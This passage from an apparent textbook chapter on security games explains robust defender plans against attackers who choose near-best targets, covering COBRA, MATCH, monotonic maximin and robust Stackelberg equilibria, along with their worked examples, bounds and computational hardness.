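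The best margin depends on guesses about the attacker, so the defender should also repeat the calculation for other plausible errors. If the attacker watches for 5 days instead of 20, the average at c = 0.4 falls from −0.6 to −1.1, and c = 0.3 becomes slightly better than c = 0.4. An and colleagues warn against tailoring a plan too closely to one number of observations. In one of their zero-sum games, the defender does better against an attacker who makes two observations than against one who makes one (−0.469 against −0.497), because the best plan exploits the few beliefs that two observations can produce. A defender who used that plan against an attacker with one observation would get −0.52.

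The choice of formulation depends on what the defender doesn't know and what evidence is available:

| What the defender doesn't know | Evidence available | Uncertainty set | Suitable formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs | Expert ranges for particular sites | An interval for each payoff | Worst-case payoffs, or limited regret |
| Which type of attacker will come | Estimates of how common each type is | A probability for each type | Bayesian plan |
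| Why the attacker might choose a slightly worse site | A rough limit on the combined error | A tolerance ε | ε-robust plan |
| How often the attacker makes each mistake | Many recorded choices | A probability for each response | Quantal response |
| What the attacker will infer from a few patrols | An estimate of how long he watches | The distribution of observed shares | Muthukumar and Sahai's rule for a long watch, direct comparison for a short one |
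| Whether patrols will go out as planned | Patrol logs | An interval around each coverage | Worst-case plan that also adjusts the defender's payoffs |
| Anything about how the attacker chooses | None | Every site | Maximin plan |

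## Computing a plan that holds against every near-best response

After choosing a tolerance ε, the defender needs the plan that does best when the attacker may choose any ε-optimal response. In 2010 Pita and colleagues showed how to compute this plan with COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption), an extension of DOBSS, the method behind the LAX schedules. COBRA guards against near-best responses and adjusts for a bias in how people judge probabilities, and either feature can be used without the other.

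### Marking the near-best responses

DOBSS marks a single site for each type of attacker, the one he attacks. COBRA has to mark every site he might attack, and that set changes with the plan. It therefore has two yes-or-no variables for each site. The variable h(s) equals 1 at one best response, and q(s) equals 1 at every ε-optimal response. As before, V(s) and D(s) are the attacker's and the defender's expected payoffs at site s, a is the attacker's highest expected payoff, and M is a very large number. With one type of attacker, the program is:

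- maximise **γ**
- subject to **h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n) = 1**
- **0 ≤ a − V(s) ≤ (1 − h(s)) × M** for every site s
- **ε × (1 − q(s)) ≤ a − V(s) ≤ ε + (1 − q(s)) × M** for every site s
- **h(s) ≤ q(s)** for every site s
- **γ ≤ D(s) + (1 − q(s)) × M** for every site s
- the usual limits on coverage

The first two constraints work as they do in DOBSS. They pick out one best response and set a to its payoff.

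The next constraint controls which sites are marked. The attacker's shortfall at site s, a − V(s), is what he gives up by attacking there instead of at his best site. If q(s) is 0, the left half requires a shortfall of at least ε, so the solver must mark every site with a smaller one. If q(s) is 1, the right half allows a shortfall of at most ε, so the solver can't mark a site with a larger one. The constraint h(s) ≤ q(s) ensures that the best response itself is marked.

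The last of the site constraints keeps γ from exceeding the defender's payoff at any marked site, and M removes this limit at unmarked sites. The largest possible γ is therefore the defender's worst payoff over the marked sites, and the solver searches for the plan that maximizes this payoff.

The left half of the marking constraint makes the plan robust by preventing the solver from leaving out sites that hurt the defender. Without it, the solver would leave them out, as DOBSS does in a tie, because that would improve the objective value. The plan is built around the worst of the near-best sites because Pita and colleagues assume that the defender can't tell which of them the attacker will choose, not that he wants to hurt the defender.

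With several types of attacker, each type gets its own h, q, a and γ, and the defender maximises the average of the γ values, weighted by how likely each type is. A problem with eight terminals and five types needs 80 yes-or-no variables, twice as many as in DOBSS.

In the two-site game with ε = 2, setting c = 0.55 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0.5 at A and −0.5 at B. The shortfall at B is 1, which is less than ε, so B must be marked and γ can't be higher than −9.1. At c = 0.5 the shortfall is exactly 2, so the solver may leave B unmarked, and γ rises to the defender's payoff at A, which is 0. Lowering c further reduces that payoff. The ε-robust plan is therefore c = 0.5, with a guaranteed value of 0.

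The defender gives up 0.4 compared with the exact-response plan's predicted value. In return, an attacker who errs by less than 2 will no longer switch to B and cause her a loss of about 9. An attacker who errs by more than 2, like the one in the previous section who watched for only 20 days, can still switch.

### From no tolerance to full caution

For any ε up to 12, the same reasoning gives the plan c = 0.6 − ε/20 and a guaranteed value of 0.4 − ε/5. In general, the guaranteed value never rises with ε, because a larger tolerance can only add sites to the marked set.

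At ε = 0, COBRA returns the exact-response plan. The left half of the marking constraint then requires only that the shortfall be at least 0, which is always true, so the solver can again mark only the favourable site in a tie. Any ε above 0 forces it to mark every tied site. In the two-site game the difference is slight when ε is small, since 0.4 − ε/5 stays close to 0.4. In the earlier example with a fixed patrol route, the value falls from 50 to just under 8.8 as soon as ε is positive.

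A fixed tolerance also keeps the plan away from the point where the attacker switches. Bulinski and colleagues describe this as a natural limit on how close the defender can come to an unstable exact-response plan. With ε = 2 in the two-site game, c must stay 0.1 below the switching point of 0.6.

At the other extreme, when ε is large, COBRA returns the maximin plan. Let K be the attacker's largest absolute payoff. No two expected payoffs can differ by more than 2K, so if ε is greater than 2K, the solver must mark every site as a near-best response. In the two-site game, K is 6, and the switch to the maximin plan comes just above ε = 12, where the guaranteed value drops from −2 to −8.

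Pita and colleagues had no procedure for choosing ε between these extremes. They used 2.5 in games with eight doors and three guards, modelled on the terminals at LAX, with payoffs between −10 and 10. They wanted plans that differed clearly from both the exact-response and the maximin plan, and 2.5 left three or four doors in the set of near-best responses. The choice was sensible for comparing methods, but it isn't evidence of how large a real attacker's mistakes are.

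In one game whose coverages are listed, the exact-response plan leaves six of the eight doors about equally good for the attacker. The defender gets 0.39 if the attacker chooses the one best for the defender and −4.57 if he chooses the worst. The plan for ε = 2.5 leaves three doors within 2.5 of the attacker's best payoff, and the defender gets −0.36 at each. At the other five, the attacker gets almost exactly 2.5 less than his best. The solver moves coverage until these five drop out of the near-best set, and protecting them further would not improve its objective. If the attacker errs by slightly more than 2.5, he may choose one of the five where the defender gets −4.58.

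### An attacker who assumes equal odds

The second part of COBRA deals with what the attacker believes about the coverage. People who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and they are slow to move away from this starting point as evidence comes in. Psychologists call this an *anchoring bias*. Pita and colleagues model it with a weighted average, where n is the number of options from which the defender draws:

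**perceived probability = α/n + (1 − α) × true probability**

An attacker who has seen nothing has α = 1 and assumes equal odds, while one who knows the plan has α = 0. COBRA calculates the attacker's payoffs V(s) from the probabilities the attacker perceives and the defender's payoffs D(s) from the true probabilities.

Suppose α = 0.5 and, to isolate the effect, ε = 0. The two-site game has two options, a patrol at A or a patrol at B, so the attacker perceives a coverage of 0.25 + 0.5c at A. He prefers A as long as this is at most 0.6. The defender can therefore raise c to 0.7 and expect 0.8, twice the exact-response value. But if the attacker sees the coverage correctly, he expects −1 at A and 1 at B, so he attacks B and the defender gets −9.4.

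Used alone in this way, anchoring exploits the attacker's bias rather than protecting the defender against it, and she loses heavily if the bias is weaker than she thought. Even an attacker with α = 0.49 would perceive a coverage of 0.602 at A and prefer B.

Nobody can estimate α that precisely. Based on trial runs, Pita and colleagues used 0.37 in one eight-door game and 0.54 in another for people who had seen five rounds of patrols. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) later estimated 0.55 from pooled data. In the two-site game with c = 0.7, an attacker with α = 0.37 perceives c as 0.626 and attacks B.

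The form of the bias also matters. In another psychological model, the bias acts on the odds instead of the probabilities. The 2010 paper set this model aside because it is hard to fit into a mixed-integer linear program. With two options and α = 0.5, the attacker's perceived odds would be the square root of the true odds. He would perceive c = 0.7 as 0.604 and attack B, so the plan fails even when the defender has α right.

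The plan becomes more predictable as the assumed α increases. At α = 0.8 and above, the two-site plan always keeps the patrol at A. Its predicted value is 2, but the result is −10 if the attacker notices. In one of the eight-door games, the plan for α = 1 always guards the same three doors. This makes sense against an attacker who has never watched the patrols, but one who has seen a few rounds could find an unguarded door.

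The two parts of COBRA can cancel out when used together. With ε = 1 and α = 0.5, the attacker's perceived margin for A over B is 7 − 10c, which must be at least 1. This gives c = 0.6, the same as the exact-response plan, which has no real margin. With ε = 4, the same bias makes the plan more cautious, lowering c from 0.4 to 0.3. This is because an attacker drawn towards equal odds overestimates A's coverage when it is below half, and the defender has to compensate. A defender who isn't confident about α should at least check what her plan yields at α = 0 before using it.

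### Limiting the defender's loss in proportion

COBRA's hard cutoff led to a different approach in 2012. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH, which ties the defender's loss from a mistake to what the attacker gives up by making it. The defender chooses a number β and accepts a loss of at most β times the attacker's own. If t is the attacker's best response, the program is:

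- maximise **γ**
- subject to **V(t) ≥ V(s)** for every site s
- **γ ≤ D(t)**
- **γ − D(s) ≤ β × (V(t) − V(s))** for every site s with c(s) < 1
- the usual limits on coverage

The solver chooses t along with the plan. The first two constraints describe an attacker who responds exactly, so γ is the value the defender predicts. The third limits the defender's loss if the attacker mistakenly chooses s instead of t. That loss, on the left side, can be at most β times the attacker's own loss, on the right, so the limit is tighter for smaller mistakes. At a tied site the right side is 0, so the defender must get at least γ there too. Fully covered sites are exempt because the defender cannot protect them any further.

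In the two-site game with β = 1 and A as the best response, if the attacker chooses B, the defender loses (4c − 2) − (−8 − 2c), or 6 + 6c, and the attacker loses 12 − 20c. The third constraint is therefore 6 + 6c ≤ 12 − 20c, which gives c ≤ 3/13. The best plan is c = 3/13, or about 0.23, with a predicted value of about −1.08. Under this plan, each side loses about 7.38 if the attacker chooses B by mistake.

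| β | Coverage of A | Predicted payoff | Defender's loss if the attacker chooses B | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −1.08 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.43 | 8.35 | 4.17 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 9.46 | 0.47 |

As β grows, the third constraint matters less and the plan approaches the exact-response plan. At β = 0, the worst result is the same as under the maximin plan, but the program's predicted value may not show this. In the two-site game, the program returns c = 0 and a predicted value of −2 because B has full coverage and is exempt. An attack on B would still give the defender −8.

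The plan for β = 4.5 is the same as COBRA's plan for ε = 2. With only two sites, every method amounts to choosing one margin, so the advantage of a gradual limit doesn't show. It appears in the eight-door game described above. The table gives the defender's payoff under four plans. The first column assumes that the attacker chooses his best door and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Plan | Attacker's best door | Worst door within 2.5 of the best | Worst door of all |
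|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-response | 0.39 | −5 | −5 |
| COBRA, ε = 2.5 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −4.58 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | −0.27 | −1.66 | −3.21 |
| Maximin | −1 | −1.63 | −1.63 |

COBRA does much better than MATCH if the attacker's mistakes stay below 2.5. If they can be larger, MATCH has the better worst case, and its predicted payoff when the attacker responds correctly is also slightly higher in this example. A defender with good evidence for a particular ε should use that knowledge, while one who only suspects that large mistakes are rarer than small ones has more reason to prefer MATCH.

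But β is harder to justify than ε. Because ε is in the attacker's units, a planner can derive it from errors in the attacker's payoffs and perceptions. By contrast, β relates the attacker's losses to the defender's, which have no common scale. If experts doubled all the attacker's payoffs in the two-site game, he would behave as before, but the plan for β = 1 would move from c = 0.23 to c = 0.39. Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 in all their experiments with people and left open how to estimate it.

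MATCH may also have guided real patrols. According to *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012), a US Coast Guard scheduling program deployed that year used MATCH, but the thesis's abstract describes the method as still under evaluation there.

### Assuming only that better sites attract more attacks

The defender has to choose both ε and β. *Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) avoids this choice. It assumes that the attacker chooses at random, is at least as likely to attack a site that is better for him as one that is worse, and attacks equally good sites equally often. The *monotonic maximin* plan gives the defender the highest average payoff that can be guaranteed against every such attacker.

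Quantal response models, in which better sites attract more attacks but mistakes occur, normally have this property whatever the value of λ, so the defender doesn't need to estimate λ. These models must usually meet other conditions too, such as giving every site some chance of attack and having attack probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding these conditions wouldn't improve the guarantee, because for any plan, some quantal response model that meets all of them gives the defender a result as close as desired to the worst case.

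The worst case has a simple form. For some number k, the attacker spreads his attacks equally over his k best sites and ignores the rest. To find the guarantee for a given plan, the defender ranks the sites by the attacker's payoff, averages her own payoff over the first one, the first two and so on, and takes the lowest average. If the ranking is s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the best plan that produces it comes from a linear program:

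- maximise **γ**
- subject to **V(s₁) ≥ V(s₂) ≥ … ≥ V(sₙ)**
- **γ ≤ (D(s₁) + … + D(sₖ)) / k** for every k from 1 to n
- the usual limits on coverage

Jiang and colleagues use a single mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables that record which site in each pair is better for the attacker. The defender could instead solve the problem separately for every ranking of the sites and keep the best result, but eight sites have 40,320 rankings. Jiang and colleagues also offer a simpler and more cautious version, which requires only that the attacker's best site be at least as likely to be attacked as any other.

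Their worked example has three sites and one patrol. The exact-response plan makes all three sites equally good for the attacker. The defender's predicted payoff is about 3.5, but she gets −3.8 if he spreads his attacks equally over the sites. The monotonic maximin plan guarantees her −3.65, and the ordinary maximin plan −4.38. Jiang and colleagues also generated 200 random games with six sites and three patrols, in which the two sides' payoffs were uncorrelated. Against the worst attacker who fits their assumption, the defender averaged 0.37 with monotonic maximin and about 0.03 or less with the exact-response, MATCH and maximin plans. Monotonic maximin was bound to score highest because it optimises the quantity being compared. The size of the difference is still informative, but it depends on the attacker being as harmful as the assumption allows.

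In the two-site game, monotonic maximin produces the exact-response plan, which the other robust methods were designed to avoid. When A is the better site for the attacker, the attacker may still choose B up to half the time, so the defender can count on only the average of 4c − 2 and −8 − 2c, which is c − 5. This rises with c, and the best plan is c = 0.6, with a guaranteed value of −4.4.

That plan relies on an indifferent attacker choosing A and B equally often. The defender can remove this dependence by lowering c to 0.599, which reduces the guarantee only slightly, to −4.401. If independent random errors with the same distribution shift the attacker's estimates at every site, he will still attack better sites more often on average, and the guarantee holds. A consistent misjudgement is more serious. If he makes the small payoff error from the earlier example, valuing an unpatrolled B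 at 4.1 instead of 4, he still attacks B every time at c = 0.6.

The assumption also ignores how much better one site is than another. An attacker may choose B half the time whether A is better by 0.02 or by 10, so widening the margin is not treated as making B a less likely choice. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the guarantee from −4.6 to −4.4, but lowers the defender's average against the attacker who watches for 20 days from −0.6 to −3.6.

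## What protection against near-best responses costs, and how hard it is to compute

In the two-site game, each extra point of ε costs the defender 0.2. Other games may charge more, and Pita and colleagues did not work out how the price behaves in general. Gan and colleagues did so for leader–follower games in their basic form, with a single type of follower and a leader who may mix her actions in any proportions. They call the solution a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*. It consists of the ε-robust plan together with the ε-optimal response that is worst for the leader. With a as the attacker's highest expected payoff, the plan solves this problem:

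**maximise, over all plans, the lowest D(s) among the sites with V(s) > a − ε**

### Why the inequality must be strict

If a response that falls short of the best by exactly ε also counted as near-best, some games would have no best plan for the leader. Gan and colleagues give an example that works for any ε between 0 and 1. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
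|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader: Middle** | 0, −ε | 1, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants to play Middle and have the follower go Right, which gives her 1. Under Middle, Left falls short of Right by exactly ε. If Left counted as near-best, her guarantee would be 0. She could rule Left out by playing Top with a small probability ξ, because the shortfall would then be ε + ξ(1 − ε), and she would get 1 − ξ. A smaller ξ is better, but ξ = 0 doesn't rule Left out, so there is no best choice. Under the strict definition, Left doesn't count as near-best even at ξ = 0, so the leader can play Middle.

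The strict inequality works in every game. Suppose a sequence of improving plans converges to a final plan. Any site that falls short by strictly less than ε under the final plan also does so under all plans close enough to it. The attacker's possible choices under the final plan were therefore already possible under the plans just before it, so the defender's guarantee can't suddenly drop when she reaches it. In the two-site game with ε = 2, this lets her use c = 0.5 itself instead of a value just below it.

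COBRA treats this boundary differently, letting the solver either count a site that falls short by exactly ε as near-best or leave it out. Gan and colleagues object that this makes the modelled attacker inconsistent, because he picks the worst site for the defender inside the tolerance but favours her at its edge. They add that COBRA's version of the equilibrium may not exist, which is true if the near-best set has to include the edge. The program always has a solution, though, because the solver can leave out any edge site that would hurt the defender. For every ε above 0, it gives the same guarantee as the strict definition, so the objection doesn't change the patrol schedule.

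### How the guarantee falls as ε grows

The price of protection depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, the largest margin by which the defender can make the attacker prefer a site, taken at the site where this is hardest. In the two-site game, the attacker prefers A by up to 12 (at c = 0) and B by up to 8 (at c = 1), so Δ is 8. (Gan and colleagues also print a formula for Δ with the maximum and minimum in the wrong order. Read literally, it could never be positive, because no plan can make two sites the strict favourite at once.)

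A site that is never the attacker's best response makes Δ negative. The planner can leave such a site out of the exact-response calculation, but not out of the robust one if the attacker's payoff there ever comes within ε of the best.

Gan and colleagues prove four things about the defender's guarantee:

- It never rises as ε grows, and it always lies between the exact-response value and the maximin value.
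- If Δ is above 0, it approaches the exact-response value as ε shrinks to 0.
- If ε is below Δ, it is at most ε/Δ lower than the exact-response value, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- It changes continuously while ε is below Δ, but it may jump once ε reaches Δ.

The earlier example with a fixed patrol route does not meet the condition in the second result. Its Δ is 0 because the attacker can never strictly prefer site 2, so the guarantee drops as soon as ε is positive. Such cases require a coincidence among the payoffs. Bulinski and colleagues show that in almost all games, the leader can get close to the exact-response value even when the attacker breaks ties against her.

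### Proving the bound by mixing two plans

The short proof of the ε/Δ bound also gives the defender a usable plan. Let x be the exact-response plan, t the site it predicts the attacker will choose, and U the plan's predicted value. Let y be a plan under which the attacker prefers t to every other site by at least Δ, which exists by the definition of Δ. The defender uses y with probability ε/Δ and x otherwise.

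The attacker's margin for t over any other site is now a weighted average of his margins under the two plans. Under x it is at least 0, because t is a best response, and under y it is at least Δ:

**margin ≥ (1 − ε/Δ) × 0 + (ε/Δ) × Δ = ε**

Every other site falls short by at least ε, which leaves t as the only ε-optimal response. The defender's payoff at t is a weighted average too. Under x it is U, and under y it is at least 0, the bottom of the scale:

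**payoff ≥ (1 − ε/Δ) × U ≥ U − ε/Δ**

The last step uses the fact that U is at most 1.

When payoffs are unscaled, the defender multiplies ε/Δ by the range of her own payoffs. In the two-site game, her payoffs run from −10 to 2, a range of 12, and Δ is 8, so the theorem guarantees at least 0.4 − 12ε/8, or 0.4 − 1.5ε. Once this falls below −8, the maximin value is the better bound.

| ε | Coverage of A | Value the plan attains | Value the theorem guarantees |
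|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −1.2 | −8 |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| just above 12 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

At ε = 2, the bound is 2.6 too low, even though the mixture in the proof is optimal. Among the plans that give A a margin of at least 8, c = 0.2 is best for the defender. Using it a quarter of the time and c = 0.6 otherwise gives c = 0.5, which is the ε-robust plan. The bound is low because the proof assumes the defender gets −10 under y, the worst payoff in the table, whereas she gets −1.2 when A is attacked at c = 0.2. A planner should therefore find the mixture and calculate the defender's payoff from it. A small ε/Δ guarantees that protection lowers that payoff only slightly, but a large ratio means just that the loss could be large.

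The same kind of mixing limits how much the defender loses by overestimating the attacker's errors. If the tolerance rises from ε to a larger ε′, still below Δ, the loss is at most (ε′ − ε)/(Δ − ε) on the 0–1 scale. For a given increase in tolerance, this limit grows as ε approaches Δ.

### Jumps and flat stretches

In the two-site game, the jump comes at 12 instead of at Δ = 8, because the defender only needs to separate A from B, and A's own margin can reach 12. The plan is c = 0 both before and after the jump.

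In other games, the leader's guarantee drops several times as ε grows. Gan and colleagues describe one with five leader actions and five responses, in which both players get 0 unless the follower picks the response that matches the leader's action. The five matches give the leader 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They can give the follower 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, which makes Δ equal to 0.1. With ε at 0.1 or less, the leader plays her favourite action and guarantees 1. Just above 0.1, the follower may pick a different response to that action, so she moves to the next one and her guarantee drops to 0.8. It drops again just above 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A planner with a rough estimate of ε should compute the guarantee for several nearby values, since a small increase in ε may lower it a lot.

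The guarantee can also stay flat. Gan and colleagues use the next game, in which Δ is 0.4, to show that the curve can have an irregular shape.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| **Leader: Middle** | 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 |

If the leader plays Bottom, the follower prefers Left by 0.1, so she guarantees herself 1 for ε up to 0.1. To widen that margin, she has to mix in Top, which lowers her guarantee by 2 for each unit of ε above 0.1. At ε = 0.2 her guarantee is 0.8, which is also what she gets from Bottom if the follower plays Right. For larger ε, she can therefore return to Bottom and still guarantee 0.8 whichever response the follower chooses.

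A robust plan can either make a near-best response less attractive to the follower or accept it because it does little harm. In the eight-door game from the previous section, COBRA's plan leaves three doors in the near-best set and pushes the other five out.

### Why the exact-response and maximin plans are poor substitutes

Gan and colleagues show that neither of the simpler plans can reliably replace the robust calculation. They give a game in which both plans lose a quarter of the payoff scale, for any ε up to 0.5.

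| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Action 2** | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Action 3** | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

The exact-response plan is action 1, which has a predicted value of 1. But the follower is indifferent between responses 1 and 2, so the leader may get only ¼. The maximin plan is action 3, which gives her ¼ whatever the follower does. Action 2 guarantees her ½, because response 3 is too poor for the follower to choose.

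This game is a special case because the follower is always indifferent between the first two responses, so Δ = 0. The two-site game has a large gap, but the simpler plans still do badly. Against an attacker with ε = 2, the ε-robust plan guarantees 0, while the exact-response plan guarantees −9.2. The maximin plan (c = 0) guarantees −2 because the defender uses coverage on B, which this attacker would never choose under that plan, instead of at A.

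### Searching through the sets of near-best responses

Computing the exact-response plan takes one linear program per site. The robust plan is harder to compute because the planner must choose which sites to exclude from the near-best set and which to allow in it, and there are 2ⁿ ways to divide n sites.

Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm tries every possible set of near-best sites, along with every choice of the attacker's favourite and the defender's worst site within that set. For each combination, a linear program finds the best plan that keeps every site outside the set at least ε below the favourite in the attacker's payoff and every site inside it at most ε below. Linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so the solution may include a site in the set that is exactly ε below the favourite. The algorithm then removes that site, which can only help the defender, because the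 program calculated the plan's value from the worst site in the larger set.

This takes 4,608 linear programs for eight sites, which is easy, but about 110 million for 20 sites. The number of patrol options matters much less because the work grows only polynomially with it. COBRA's yes-or-no variables cover the same combinations. A good solver can skip many of them, but its worst-case running time is also exponential.

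If ε is below Δ, the planner can avoid the search by mixing the exact-response plan with y. This takes n linear programs for the exact-response plan and one more for y, and the mixture's guarantee is within ε/Δ of the best possible. The difficult cases are those with a small Δ and a defender who wants a lot of protection.

### Why close approximation is hard

A better algorithm is unlikely to eliminate the search in general. Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to find a plan whose guarantee is within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of responses and payoffs run from 0 to 1.

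They start from a puzzle known to be NP-hard, called exact cover by 3-sets. It gives a list of three-element sets drawn from 3k elements and asks whether some k of the sets contain every element exactly once. Gan and colleagues build a game in which the leader has one action for each set. The follower has a safe response, which always gives the leader 1/k, and two groups of dangerous ones:

- **One response for each element.** It gives the leader 0. It is near-best unless the leader plays the sets containing that element with a total probability of about 1/k or more.
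- **One response for each set.** It gives the leader a payoff equal to the probability with which she plays that set. It becomes near-best once that probability rises above a tiny threshold.

To guarantee 1/k, the leader has to cover every element with a probability of about 1/k. Each set she plays with more than negligible probability must have a probability of at least 1/k, so she can use at most k such sets, and together they must cover every element. With six elements and k = 2, for example, she could play {1, 2, 3} half the time and {4, 5, 6} the other half, for a guarantee of ½.

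If the puzzle has no solution, her guarantee is at most slightly above 1/(2k). To get more, she would have to give every set in use a probability above 1/(2k). Two such sets that shared an element would give that element too much coverage and leave too little for another. An algorithm that reliably came close enough to the best guarantee to distinguish 1/k from 1/(2k) would therefore solve the puzzle.

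The result concerns errors that shrink as the game grows. For a fixed error θ, Gan and colleagues offer a method whose running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows slowly, here with the logarithm of n. The method uses a grid of plans whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k, where k is now ln(2n)/(2θ²), rounded up. By a sampling argument, every plan has a grid plan that gives the leader the same payoff to within θ at every response.

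The leader's payoffs barely change near any one grid plan, so the method treats them as fixed there. For a chosen target payoff, it then needs to exclude every response that gives the leader less than the target. It uses linear programs to check whether some nearby plan keeps the follower's payoff from each of these responses at least ε below the payoff from the follower's best response. This requires checking only n targets instead of 2ⁿ sets of responses.

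This matters more for theory than for patrols. With eight doors and three guards, there are 56 ways to place the guards, and an error of a tenth of the payoff scale needs k = 139. The grid has about 10⁴⁹ plans, while the exact algorithm needs 4,608 linear programs. Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time method exists for every fixed error, and note that a similar gap for Nash equilibria took about ten years to close.

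### How payoff structure can make the problem easier

Several later papers study the same question in related problems. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, consider a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a receiver who may pick any near-best action. They also find a quasi-polynomial method, and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem exactly unless P = NP. An exact solution can be computed quickly if there are few possible states of the world or few receiver actions. Sinha studies players who weigh uncertain rewards with a measure of risk, and finds that even approximate equilibria are NP-hard to compute.

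The same problem is easier for contracts. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, consider an employer who promises payments that depend on results, and a worker who may choose any action within ε of the best. As in a patrol game, each action must either be unattractive enough for the worker to reject or good enough for the employer to accept. But here both conditions cap the expected payment for that action, so only the looser cap matters. Once the employer has fixed the worker's best action and the near-best action that is worst for the employer, only n + 1 cases remain, each a linear program. Robustness also lowers the employer's payoff by at most 2√ε − ε on a 0–1 scale, whatever the inducibility gap, and the guarantee never jumps.

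Simple patrol problems have a similar structure, but the hardness proof doesn't directly apply to them because it relies on responses for which the same leader action helps both players. In the standard patrol model, a patrol at the attacked site always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Suppose each patrol guards one site, and the defender wants to know if she can guarantee a payoff γ. She picks a site t to be the attacker's favourite and gives it just enough coverage to get γ there. More would only lower the attacker's payoff at t and force her to make the other sites less attractive too. Every other site must be no better for the attacker than t, and must either be worse for the attacker by at least ε or give the defender at least γ. More coverage at a site helps meet all of these conditions, so each one sets a minimum coverage, and the defender can choose whichever of the last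 two options needs less coverage at that site. If the minimum coverages for some choice of t add up to no more than the number of patrols, she can guarantee γ. She then tries higher or lower values of γ to find the highest she can guarantee.

In the two-site game with ε = 2, the defender can test γ = 0 by adding up the coverage each site needs. Site A needs a coverage of 0.5, which leaves the attacker with a payoff of 1 there. Site B can never give the defender 0, so she has to lower the attacker's payoff there to −1, which also takes a coverage of 0.5. The total is 1, which exactly matches her one patrol. For γ = 0.1, each site would need 0.525, and the total of 1.05 is more than she has. With eight doors, each value of γ takes at most 64 such calculations, and this number grows only with the square of the number of sites.

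The method also works for patrols on routes if they may always skip sites, which is the condition Guo and colleagues needed for their small shifts in coverage. If any plan guarantees γ, its patrols can skip sites until they deliver only the minimum coverages, and a linear program over the listed routes can check whether the patrols can deliver exactly those coverages. Air marshals can't skip a flight in the middle of a tour, so the defender may be unable to lower one site's coverage without changing others, and then can't choose each site's coverage separately. Separate choices also fail when there are several types of attacker, because the same coverage has to serve them all. In that case, even the exact-response plan is NP-hard to compute. For these problems, the planner can use COBRA's mixed-integer program, or mix two plans if there is one type of attacker and ε is well below Δ.

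## Planning for the worst payoffs, patrol errors or targets

The ε-robust plan combines every kind of error into one tolerance. A defender who knows more about the errors, for example that one payoff is uncertain or that patrols sometimes fail, can set a limit on each error and plan for the worst case within those limits. If the defender knows nothing about the attacker, they have to treat every site as a possible target, which makes the calculation much simpler.

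### Assuming nothing about the attacker

The maximin plan comes from a single linear program:

- maximise **γ**
- subject to **γ ≤ D(s)** for every site s
- the usual limits on coverage

The optimization problem doesn't include the attacker's payoffs. For a given coverage, the largest possible γ is the defender's payoff at her worst site, so the solver moves coverage to that site until another becomes equally bad.

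Maximin planning usually spreads the patrols out. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games* (2011), give an example with one patrol and five sites. The maximin plan covers four of them with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.25, and the defender's expected payoff is −2.31 if any of these four is attacked. It leaves out the fifth, where her payoff is −1 even if the attack is unopposed. The exact-response plan has a predicted value of −0.31, which is 2 higher than the payoff the maximin plan guarantees without assuming anything about the attacker's response.

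In the two-site game, the defender's payoff at B is −8 − 2c, which is below her payoff at A for every c, so γ depends on B alone. The best plan is c = 0, which keeps the patrol always at B and guarantees the defender −8. An attacker who responds exactly to this plan attacks A, and the defender gets −2.

Patrolling B improves the defender's worst result by only 2, but the program would assign the patrol there even for an improvement of 0.01. It would move coverage to A only if the defender's payoff at B could rise to −2, her payoff at an unguarded A, and even full coverage of B leaves that payoff at −8. The plan would be the same if the attacker had no interest in B. Once B is fully covered, a second patrol can't raise γ above −8, so a plan that leaves the second patrol idle is still optimal under the program. A defender who uses maximin should therefore run a second calculation to choose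 among the plans with the same guarantee.

### Ranges for the attacker's payoffs

If experts can give a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, the defender can often rule out some targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that the attacker knows his own payoffs and responds exactly, while the defender knows only the ranges. She plans for the combination of payoffs that is worst for her.

For a given plan, each site has a highest and a lowest expected payoff for the attacker. Let R be the largest of the lowest payoffs. The attacker can get at least R, so he never chooses a site whose highest payoff is below R. Any other site is a *possible target*, because he would choose it if its payoffs were at the top of their ranges and every other site's were at the bottom.

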